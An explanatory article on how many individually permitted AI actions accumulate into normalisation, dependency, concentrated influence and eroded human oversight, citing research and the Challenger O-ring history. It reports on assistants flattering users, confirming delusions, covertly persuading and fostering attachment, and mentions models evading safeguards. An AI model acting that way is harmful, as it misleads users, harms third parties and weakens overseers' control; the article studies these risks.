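# How small, permitted AI actions add up: normalisation, dependency, concentrated influence and weaker oversight

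## What accumulated effects are and why case-by-case checks miss them

An accumulated effect of artificial intelligence (AI) is a change in people or institutions that many AI actions produce together but no single action would produce alone. These actions can be as ordinary as answering a question, making a recommendation or drafting a letter. Much work on AI safety deals with conspicuous failures, such as a model explaining how to make a weapon. Accumulated effects are a different problem because they can arise even when every system does only what its rules allow.

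Suppose a person quarrels with a friend and asks an assistant whether this proves that others cannot be trusted. The reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks no content rule. The person returns the next evening with another detail, and again a week later. Each time, the assistant confirms the same account in terms closer to what the person already accepts, and the person finds it harder to consider other explanations, such as that the friend was tired or a message was ambiguous. This example is adapted from *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), which presents it as an illustration, not as evidence that assistants generally behave this way.

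Each reply in the example is a compliant action, meaning a system's action that breaks no rule and would pass review on its own. Together, the replies narrow what the person can consider, which is their accumulated effect. Such effects can extend beyond one person, and four kinds matter for whole professions and societies.

Normalisation occurs when a repeated practice becomes the standard people use to judge later practice. A team that has let an AI system send a hundred messages without checking them may come to see checking as excessive caution.

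A person or organisation is dependent on an AI system if they perform worse without it than they did before adopting it, or if they cannot stop using it without unacceptable disruption. A translator whose unaided work has become worse since adopting the system is dependent, and so is a company that has dismissed everyone who knew the old procedure.

Influence becomes concentrated when a few systems, or the people who control them, shape a growing share of beliefs or decisions. If thousands of employers screen applicants with the same model, they may all reject the same applicant, even though each employer's decision to buy the model was defensible.

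Oversight is people's ability to notice what a system does, judge it, and stop or correct it. It can weaken while every formal review stays in place. A reviewer who has approved five hundred sound recommendations in a row may read the next one less closely.

Some writers fear that such effects could combine into gradual disempowerment, a step-by-step loss of human influence over society without any takeover.

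### The unit of assessment

Each check applies to a particular kind of thing. A content filter screens an output, an accident investigation examines an incident, and an approval procedure assesses a product. Accumulated effects occur across something larger, such as a series of exchanges, a population of users or an institution. A check can therefore be entirely accurate about the item it covers and still provide no information about accumulated effects.

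Developers and researchers mostly test AI models in small units. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts or tasks. Of these, 79% used the proportion of binary outcomes, such as harmful or harmless, as their main or only measure. 81% tested only for risks that the designers had defined in advance, such as toxic language, and just two of the 210 looked for failures that nobody had foreseen. A tester could give a pass-fail score to a whole month of conversations, but the score would still not record the slight shifts in one direction that accumulate.

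Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) criticise the format more directly in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They write that most benchmarks score a reply to a single prompt, and so miss behaviour that becomes concerning only through repetition or appears only after several turns of conversation. They cite a finding that 15 leading language models did about 39% worse, on average, on ordinary tasks when the same instructions arrived over several turns instead of one. This result doesn't measure effects on people, but it is a reason to doubt that one-turn scores predict behaviour in longer conversations.

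Their own benchmark is a partial exception to the pattern. A language model plays a teenager or an adult and talks with the model under test for six turns, and another model judges the transcript. Across ten models and 48,540 conversations, the tested models avoided the specified harms in 53.1% of evaluations. Six turns would cover at most the first evening of the quarrel. Because the user is also simulated, the result describes only the assistant's behaviour. Li and colleagues point out that simulated distress or dependence cannot establish that real people become distressed or dependent.

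In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use two terms from linguistics to distinguish risks that are visible at one point in time (synchronic) from those that build up over continued use (diachronic). They argue that many risks are diachronic, but that alignment research, the work of making AI systems act on human values, has so far concentrated on synchronic ones. For example, a user may mention depressive thoughts in a single conversation, but only the trend across many conversations gives a full picture of the danger. The position paper *Position* (2026) adds that a model can look well aligned in single-session tests and still do harm through repeated small nudges to beliefs and habits.

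The people affected may not be users. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) distinguish harms to the individual, to a demographic group, to third parties and to society, and argue that harms at the higher levels are different in kind from a sum of individual harms. They cite studies in which flattering systems made users surer that they were right and less willing to settle conflicts with others. In the quarrel, the third party is the friend, whom no test of the assistant's replies would include.

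Earlier work has also proposed widening the unit of evaluation. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) set out three layers of evaluation: what a system can do, what happens when people interact with it, and how it affects the wider systems in which it operates.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable models, focuses on individual incidents. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, catastrophic risk covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what qualifies, including tampering that causes serious harm, loss of control that results in injury, and a model's deliberate evasion of safeguards. A million decisions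 that were each slightly worse would not fit any of these categories.

European law goes further in places. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems, and the European Commission's *Recital 29* includes harms "that may be accumulated over time" in that prohibition, even if the provider did not intend them. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, combines two approaches, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*. Under its notice-and-action rules, a platform assesses each item that someone reports and may remove it. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess systemic risks, including effects on mental well-being.

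The Centre, a think tank, illustrates the limits of removing individual items with the death of Molly Russell, aged 14. In the last six months of her life, platforms showed her more than 2,100 items related to depression, self-harm and suicide. An inquest found that she died from self-harm while online material was affecting her badly. Taking down any one item would have changed very little. Systemic assessment has not solved this problem so far either. Civil society groups that read the first round of platforms' reports found that the companies played down the risks and gave no verifiable data on whether their countermeasures worked.

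### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues call the general error "trajectory neglect", which means underrating harms that grow out of a history of use because safety work prioritises vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. Assessors make this error when they find no unacceptable replies in a sample and conclude that the system is safe for sustained use. A bigger sample does not fix the problem, and neither does sampling whole conversations if the assessor labels only the final answer.

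They give three reasons why accumulated harms are hard to see, and the first is salience. An investigator can copy a dangerous answer and show it to a colleague, but a slow decline in someone's willingness to consider other views leaves no single record to show. A supportive reply looks appropriate to an outsider who cannot see the pattern it belongs to. Salience affects organisations as well as public debate, because a failure with a clear record is easier to reproduce and to assign to a team.

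Accumulated effects are hard to attribute to an AI system because people bring their own beliefs, needs and relationships to it. If a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may have turned to the assistant because of it, or both. Effects on institutions are also hard to attribute, because an institution's results reflect many AI-assisted decisions mixed with staffing, habits and outside events.

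Accumulated effects are also harder to measure. A test of outputs has a target behaviour and a repeatable score, whereas a study of change requires its designers to choose an outcome, a duration, a baseline and which differences between people matter. An average over everyone can also conceal a subgroup that fares badly. The Centre for Future Generations makes this last point about social media, arguing that "screen time" combines such different people and uses that studies were bound to find a small, contested average effect, whether or not some users were seriously harmed. It also blames the platforms for withholding detailed data that could settle the question. The argument about averages is sound, but it doesn't establish that serious harm occurred, because a small average is equally compatible with severe harm to a few people and with hardly any harm to anyone. Li and colleagues are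 more careful, warning that badly designed subgroup analysis also produces unreliable findings.

Li and colleagues present trajectory neglect as a thesis in a position paper and do not measure how often assessors make the mistake. The benchmark review is consistent with the thesis but does not prove it. An obvious objection is that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues answer that the evidence should match the claim, so a tool for one isolated task needs far less evidence than a persistent personal adviser. They argue that low visibility is a poor reason to take accumulated harms less seriously, but they do not claim that these harms are worse than catastrophic ones.

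### Two older ideas

Economists described this problem long before chatbots existed. *The tyranny of small decisions* (Kahn, 1966) uses the example of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The train ran in all weathers but was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or air when they could. Revenue fell, and the railway closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of the same travellers. They had chosen how to travel one trip at a time, always assuming the train would still be there tomorrow, without ever deciding that Ithaca should have no train.

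Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reproduces a passage in which Kahn argued that a hundred consumers who each choose option x may bring about a large outcome X that they would not have voted for. He blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which people choose. A firm that hands routine tasks to an AI system one at a time is in a similar position. After some years it may have no junior staff who learned the work, even though it never decided to stop training them.

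The parallel with the quarrel is weaker because Ithaca's travellers still wanted their train after it had gone, so asking them would have shown that something was wrong. A person whose outlook has narrowed may be content with it. Ifländer and colleagues make this point about emotional responses, which may feel entirely authentic to a person even after a system has reshaped them. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test for accumulated effects of this kind.

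The other idea, structural risk, comes from AI policy. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) uses the term for risk that arises when a technology changes people's environment and incentives. The paper adds this category because the two usual ones, misuse (someone uses a system unethically) and accidents (a system behaves in unintended ways), focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, and so on a culprit or a defect. Its historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, which worked as intended and which nobody misused. On one prominent but disputed account, the railways' interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to bring on and widen the war.

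Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in such situations, changing any one person's conduct would hardly change the risk. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Structural risk and accumulated effects only partly overlap. An AI system that could track another state's hidden missile submarines might unsettle nuclear deterrence as soon as it existed, without any accumulation. The quarrel, by contrast, can go wrong without rivalry or market pressure. The two overlap when many reasonable choices change the conditions for later ones, as when each firm that drops a manual check makes it harder for its competitors to keep theirs.

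### When a change counts as harm

Li and colleagues stress that neither repetition nor change is harmful in itself. Repeated use can strengthen learning, and advice is often meant to change what someone believes or does. They cite research in which, over the course of a week, people felt momentarily less lonely after using AI companions. Someone who talks to an assistant every day and comes to see a friendship differently may simply understand it better.

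A change therefore counts as harm only if three conditions are met. Someone must name the adverse outcome and explain why it is adverse, in terms that others can dispute. There must be a baseline for comparison, either an earlier state or a comparable group. And there must be evidence that the AI system caused the difference, since a change that coincides with use may have other causes. In the quarrel, the outcome might be the number of explanations the person can give for a friend's behaviour, or whether the two make up. The baseline might be the same person before the first session. To test causation, researchers could randomly assign some people to an assistant that raises alternatives and others to one that only reassures.

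Li and colleagues discuss two trials that show why it matters whether a link is causal. In one, Fang and colleagues assigned chatbot users to different modes of interaction and types of conversation, then followed them for four weeks. In the updated report, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes measured, which included loneliness. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the researchers had not randomised the amount of use, so lonelier people may simply have talked to it more.

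Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the quarrel. Over three weeks, repeated interaction with sycophantic AI, which agrees with users unduly, affected where people sought advice and made human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying to them. This is a specific and plausibly adverse outcome, but the finding is limited to the response styles and population studied, and three weeks is short compared with the length of most friendships.

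## How small effects add up: sums, interactions and thresholds

Whether small effects build up depends on how much of each one is left when the next arrives. In the quarrel, an evening of one-sided reassurance may have worn off by the following week, or most of it may still be there. A simple equation keeps track of both the arrivals and the fading:

S(t+1) = (1 − d)·S(t) + n·a

S(t) is the stock, meaning the size of the accumulated effect in month t. The number of uses per month is n, the effect of one use is a, and d is the share of the stock that fades each month. Suppose that someone uses a system 200 times a month and that each use shifts them by 0.01 points on some scale. Every month then adds 2 points. The monthly loss grows along with the stock, because it is a share of it, and the stock stops growing once the loss equals the 2 points coming in. That happens at

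S* = n·a/d

If 10% fades each month, the stock settles at 20. If 1% fades, it settles at 200, even though each use has the same small effect. Halving the effect of each use lowers the final level as much as doubling the speed of recovery does, so testing single uses can't show where the stock will settle.

A short trial can't show it either. Starting from zero, the stock after t months is (n·a/d)·(1 − (1 − d)^t). After three months it is 5.4 in the fast-fading case and 5.9 in the slow one, a gap that most studies would miss. After a year the stocks are 14 and 23. The fast-fading stock reaches half its final level in under seven months, while the slow one takes almost six years.

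These numbers are invented, and the equation treats n, a and d as constant, though in practice they change. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks over time. If n doubles, the level at which the stock settles also doubles.

### How fast effects fade

The best measurements of d come from political persuasion, because researchers have gone back to the same people months later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems argued for policy positions in text conversations of about 15 minutes. Agreement rose by 12.9 percentage points, and 1.9 points of that increase remained when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. A steady loss of about 17% a month over ten months would produce that result.

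The loss is probably not steady, though. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If the loss continued at that rate, nothing measurable would remain after ten months. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears within weeks and the rest fades slowly.

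The residue could accumulate. Suppose 85% of each use's effect vanishes at once and the other 15%, the residue, fades by 1% a month. With the same 200 uses, the residue alone would settle at 30, above the 20 in the example where the whole effect fades by 10% a month.

Outside politics, the evidence on how long effects last is mixed. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), people in India, Singapore and the United States received help with checking facts. A week later, no form of help had left a significant gain in telling true claims from false ones, and the decline was concentrated among those who had used a chatbot. By contrast, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that reflective conversations with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and that the estimated gain was the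 same size after 14 days. That estimate is imprecise, however, and the data would also fit a loss of nearly half the gain.

Persistence can also be misleading. In the healthcare experiment *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients could consult a chatbot through a link that expired after their visit. Three to six months later, physicians' practice showed no lasting change, but an effect on the patients' diagnostic tests remained. The paper leaves two explanations open. One encounter may have durably changed what patients asked for, which would mean a small d. Or patients may have kept consulting other AI tools, in which case the old effect may have faded while new uses replaced it.

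### Repetition and scale

One person can use a system a thousand times, or a thousand people can each use it once. The arithmetic differs. Take a hypothetical harm with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per use, independent of all other uses. One person's chance of suffering it at least once in 1,000 uses is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

At 100 million uses a day, the same chance gives about 10,000 cases daily, even if nobody uses the system twice. That is a modest number of uses by current standards. OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), so 100 million uses a day would mean an average of one use per person every ten days.

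Many actions produce an accumulated effect when their results combine in one outcome. For instance, a tiny shift of opinion means little to any one voter, but across an electorate it could decide a close election. Ten thousand separate harms, each caused by a single action, are serious, but they are not an accumulated effect unless they also combine.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, for example because the assistant confirmed a delusion. They calculate that 100 million daily chatbot conversations would include about 76,000 such cases. This is a count of risky conversations, not of people harmed. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that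 a distorted belief had actually taken hold, and they regard this rate as a likely lower bound.

For privacy reasons, the researchers looked only at single transcripts, so they can't tell whether 76,000 conversations would involve 76,000 people or a much smaller group who come back every day. The difference affects how many people are harmed. Suppose that in the hypothetical example, 1% of users face a 1 in 100 chance of harm per use and everyone else faces none. There are still 10,000 cases a day. But after 1,000 uses each, almost everyone in the vulnerable 1% has been harmed and nobody else has, whereas an evenly spread risk would have harmed 9.5% of all users.

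Small effects probably cluster to some extent. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion, or for users handing over value-laden judgments and decisions, in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The rate was also higher when users were more vulnerable.

### When effects interact

In the stock equation, every use has the same effect, whatever came before it. Li and colleagues object to treating accumulation as such a count. Repeating an answer can make it seem more credible, and an assistant's request for information can become more persuasive once the user trusts it. Details a user disclosed for separate tasks can reveal much more when combined. The same replies may therefore have a different result in a different order, and a later reply can correct an earlier one.

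Sharma and colleagues argue that there is also a longer feedback loop, though they do not measure it. Someone who acts on a distorted belief may end up in circumstances that reflect it, and so move further from what they value. In the quarrel, if a person stops calling a friend because an AI confirmed their suspicion, the friendship soon grows colder, and they can then report that coldness to the assistant.

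To include such feedback in the equation, we can make the effect of one use a + b·S, so that it grows with the stock. The stock then settles at n·a/(d − n·b). In the fast-fading example, a feedback term n·b of 5% raises that level from 20 to 40. If n·b reaches 10%, it cancels the fading and the stock never settles.

People also use several systems at once. This is the main concern of *The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI applications that regulators class as low-risk. It distinguishes three ways exposures might combine. Šucha describes them in words, and the formulas here are the simplest that fit those descriptions. Let x₁ and x₂ be a person's exposure to two systems, say a content feed and a companion chatbot, and let E be the total effect.

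- Additive: E = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. The total is the sum of the separate effects.
- Synergistic: E = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + k·x₁x₂, with k above zero. Each system strengthens the other.
- Threshold: E is close to zero while x₁ + x₂ stays below some level T, and large above it.

Some made-up scores show how the predictions differ:

| Model | Feed only | Companion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 3 | 5 |
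| Synergistic | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 9 |

If effects are additive, researchers can study each system separately and add up the results. If they are synergistic, that method underestimates the total. Giving up the feed also helps people who use the companion far more than people who don't (6 points against 2). If there is a threshold, studies of light users will find no effect and may wrongly reassure people. Researchers can't tell a synergy from a threshold by looking only at people who use both systems, since either would produce a 9. They would need to study people who use only one system, at several levels of use, to see whether the effect rises steadily or jumps.

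Toxicologists recognise that combined exposures can also weaken each other, a possibility Šucha's three models leave out. The US Environmental Protection Agency notes that exposures to several stressors may weaken or amplify each other, and are generally not additive unless the stressors act in the same way. In the synergistic formula, k would be negative when the effects weaken each other. For example, an assistant that supplies context for what a feed shows might cancel part of the feed's effect.

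### Measuring exposure

Using any of these models requires a measure of exposure. Šucha proposes five dimensions: how often someone interacts with AI systems, for how long (per session and over a lifetime), how strongly each system shapes their thinking through personalisation and the pursuit of engagement, how many different systems they use, and at what stage of life. In the stock equation, frequency corresponds to n and the strength of each system's influence to a. None of the five corresponds to d, so two people with identical exposure could end up at very different levels if one regularly spends time away from AI and recovers.

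Šucha also separates documented effects from plausible and speculative ones. Researchers have documented that people who often use several media at once are somewhat more easily distracted, though the evidence is mostly correlational and the effects are small. A plausible mechanism is that people's attention reorganises when outside systems do the filtering for them. A speculative claim is that whole populations lose some capacity for sustained attention, which would make democratic debate harder.

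He names three results that would weaken this last hypothesis: long-term studies that find no change beyond people's existing traits, no difference between populations with different exposure, or changes that are fully reversible. He does the same for emotional dependency, social connection, decision-making and identity. Much of the evidence he cites concerns phones, satellite navigation and social media, and he acknowledges that applying it to AI requires further validation.

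### How far the comparison with pollution holds

Šucha takes this framework from environmental health and calls low-risk AI a "mental contaminant". Regulators once considered low levels of lead acceptable, and the damage to children became clear only decades later. He proposes monitoring and assessment modelled on environmental regulation.

The comparison with pollutants is useful partly because pollutants come in mixtures, so testing them one at a time can miss their joint effect. Pollutants also harm some people more than others, as lead does with children, and people's responses to AI vary too. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. About 45% came to like it more and feel sadder when conversations ended, while 18% came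 to like it less and feel less sad. Another 23% liked it less but felt sadder when conversations ended, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of dependency.

The third similarity is delay. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), hospital staff described an early period when AI-assisted planning let them treat more patients and nothing seemed wrong. "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" an administrator asked. Some staff later said they would struggle to keep up without the system. These personal accounts do not measure how much anyone's ability changed, but they show how immediate benefits can hide a slow loss.

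The comparison with lead fails to account for choice. Šucha concedes that people use technology consciously, whereas contamination happens to them. Users can notice what an AI system is doing and react. They also benefit from it, as the people in the humility trial did, while nobody benefits from lead in the blood. Exposure to lead should therefore be as close to zero as possible, but applying the same rule to AI would eliminate its benefits as well as its harms.

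There is also no agreed measure of dose. A doctor can measure the concentration of lead in a child's blood, but counting messages is a poor measure of exposure to AI, because twenty messages about a spreadsheet and twenty about a failing marriage are hardly the same exposure. Kirk and colleagues came closer than most to measuring a true dose. They used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activations, to set how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, on a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). Appeal and attachment peaked at about +0.5 and were lower at +1, a decline that none of Šucha's three models predicts. The scale covers only one trait of one model and gives no way to compare that model with a news feed.

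### Signs that effects fade and do not build up

Effects fade without building up if people who have used a system many times are no further from their baseline than people who used it once, when both groups are measured the same time after their last use. A flat line during continued use is weaker evidence of this, because effects that have built up can also level off. If 60% of the accumulated effect fades each month, it reaches 94% of its final level within three months and then stays level for as long as the person keeps using the system. To find out whether the effect would go away, researchers have to withdraw the system and measure again.

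*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. The researchers gave 3,160 Americans a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Opinions in that group moved by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, another group had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

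Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in persuasion over the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would find to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but they were no more persuaded.

The effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the final survey and 0.059 among those with an opening in the past week, which suggests that it fades quickly. The researchers caution that the difference may not be causal, since people who discuss economics just before a survey may differ from the rest. The experiment also involved little persuasion, and 40% of the group never saw the subject mentioned. It is good evidence that rare, passing remarks do not build up over two months,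 but it does not show what frequent remarks would do.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of flattering AI in which exposure was frequent but only some effects grew over time. Participants felt slightly better understood by the AI as the weeks passed, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Their mood after sessions and their certainty stayed flat or declined slightly. The shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early and then persisted, which fits an effect that accumulates quickly and then levels off.

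Kirk and colleagues found a similar split. Participants rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Most of that rise came in the final week, so it may partly reflect participants' sadness about soon losing access.

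The researchers also compared the month of daily use with a single session. Daily use of a relationship-seeking model increased people's desire for future AI companionship by about 6 points, while one session had no detectable effect a month later. Accumulation may not explain this difference, because the daily users answered at the end of their month of conversations, while the others had gone a month without any. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies either.

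*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a follow-up after the assigned use ended. For 21 days, some participants talked to a companion chatbot and others played word games. Four weeks later, 40 of the 65 word-game players who answered said they had kept playing after the study, while 14 of the 65 chatbot users said they had kept using the chatbot. Only six of those 14 were still using it by then.

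## Normalisation: how repeated success changes what counts as acceptable

People can see an accumulated effect only if they compare it with a fixed standard, and normalisation moves the standard. For example, a team that lets an AI system send messages unchecked probably began with something harmless, such as appointment reminders. The team debated even that at first, but nothing went wrong, and after a few weeks nobody thought of leaving the reminders unchecked as a decision. When a colleague then suggested letting the system answer complaints too, it didn't seem very different from what they already did. The same proposal would have looked like a large step on the first day, when people still read every message.

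Normalisation can happen without anyone being careless. Comparing a proposal with current practice is usually sensible, because that is what people know most about. But as long as no failure comes to light, each accepted step becomes the baseline for judging the next one.

### The Challenger O-rings

The classic case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas, with the second as a backup to the first. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, both organisations increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

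| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches eroded from a primary ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | NASA accepted some erosion: analysis put the maximum at 0.090 inches, and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Hot gas past primary rings and, for the first time, signs of heat on a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but" acceptable |
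| April 1985 | 0.171 inches eroded from a primary ring that never sealed, and 0.032 inches from its backup | NASA imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, told the commission that reviewers asked whether new damage was "within our experience base" and whether earlier tests and analysis still held. Experience is a poor limit, because every flight that survives worse damage extends it. The analysis should have set a firmer limit, but when erosion in April 1985 reached almost twice the calculated maximum, managers blamed a faulty leak test, changed the test and kept flying.

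The leak test itself had made damage more common. It forced air through the joint, which could blow holes in the protective putty and let jets of hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. The shuttle flew with eroded rings, nothing happened, and people concluded that they could lower their standards a little for the next flight.

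The sociologist Diane Vaughan came to a different view. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found in the original documents that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it. She had been looking for a case of organisational misconduct, and the commission's report had seemed to offer one. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) calls what happened the normalisation of deviance. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she rejects the comparison with roulette because engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly. She calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

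Feynman and Vaughan describe the same events but disagree about whether the people involved knew they were gambling. If Vaughan is right, telling them not to gamble would have changed little. But her finding that NASA followed its procedures has at least one exception. NASA's rules required staff to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the commission found that managers at that level apparently didn't know about this constraint.

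### When the rule itself moves

Normalisation can occur even when every action complies with the rules, although the word "deviance" suggests that a rule has been broken. Suppose the messaging team's policy requires staff to make "appropriate" checks, and the team leader decides what that means. Staff can go from reading every message to reading one in ten without ever breaking the policy, because the meaning of "appropriate" has changed.

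NASA's procedures allowed waivers, but the engineers also expected the O-rings to show no erosion at all, and they could measure any erosion after each flight in thousandths of an inch. The Challenger commission could therefore reconstruct the drift from documents. An organisation that hands work to an AI system may never write down what it originally expected. If nobody recorded how many messages staff read in the first month, an investigator has no baseline to compare with current practice.

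### What a clean record proves

People relax a standard because nothing has gone wrong, so it matters how much a clean record can prove. Let p be the chance that a single run fails. If runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

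The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 300, as high as 1%. At a 1% failure rate, a team that sends 1,000 messages a month would send about ten bad ones.

Before Challenger's last launch, shuttles had flown 24 times without the loss of a crew, which puts the chance of a loss on any one flight below about 12%, at 95% confidence. Feynman, in *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. The flight record could hardly settle the disagreement, because even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. To support the managers' figure from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

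The formula is also reliable only if the next run resembles the earlier ones. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. The commission later added the undamaged flights. Rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The joint temperature at launch was 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, so the earlier safe flights were little evidence that this one would be safe.

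A team makes a similar mistake if it treats 300 messages that somebody reviewed before sending as evidence that the system can work without review. Those messages show how well the system and the reviewer work together. The team can't use them to judge the system alone unless it recorded how often the reviewer had to correct a draft.

Gradual delegation creates the same problem. Suppose a team gives the system slightly more freedom after every 20 clean runs. By the end of the tenth stage, the team has seen 200 successes in a row, but only the last 20 were at the current level of freedom. Twenty clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of about 14%.

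A clean record can also be the result of luck. If 1,000 teams use a system that fails on average once in 100 runs, about 366 of them will see no failure in their first 100. Those teams will feel they have good reason to relax, although the system is no safer for them than for the others.

### Sliding standards and shifting baselines

Small relaxations can greatly weaken a standard. If each round of decisions relaxes it by 5% of its current level, 0.95^k of it remains after k rounds. With one round a month, a team that began by reading every message would read about 49% of them after 14 months and about 10% after 45 months.

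The cuts also shrink, from 5 percentage points in the first month to about 2.6 in the fourteenth, so the later proposals look more modest than the first. A monitoring system that compares each month only with the month before can miss the overall decline. A limit tied to the starting point, such as a rule that checking must never fall more than 10% below its original level, would stop the decline early by blocking the third cut.

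Real standards don't always slide this smoothly. NASA's moved in jumps, often after a flight with new damage. The calculation shows only that standards can slide without large steps.

A standard can even fall without anyone changing their mind. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks it saw at the start of its career as normal. Stocks shrink during that career, and the next generation takes the smaller stocks as its baseline. Each scientist may judge the decline in their own time quite accurately while the profession loses track of the total decline.

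Staff turnover could do the same to the messaging team. People who join when the team reads one message in ten will think that is the normal amount of checking, and if a manager asks them whether standards have slipped, they will honestly answer no. Pauly wanted his field to use old anecdotal accounts of catches. A team could use its early logs in the same way, or talk to someone who has left.

### What experienced users do

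As people gain experience with AI agents, they more often let them act without approving each action, but they also interrupt them more often. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping), while experienced users interrupted in about 9%.

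Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. In its account, beginners approve every step, while experienced users let the agent work, monitor it and step in when something needs redirecting, so their supervision is better targeted. But the same figures could come from users whose standards have relaxed and who now allow actions they would once have questioned.

The rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users are still paying some attention, but weaker evidence that they catch mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to carry on alone.

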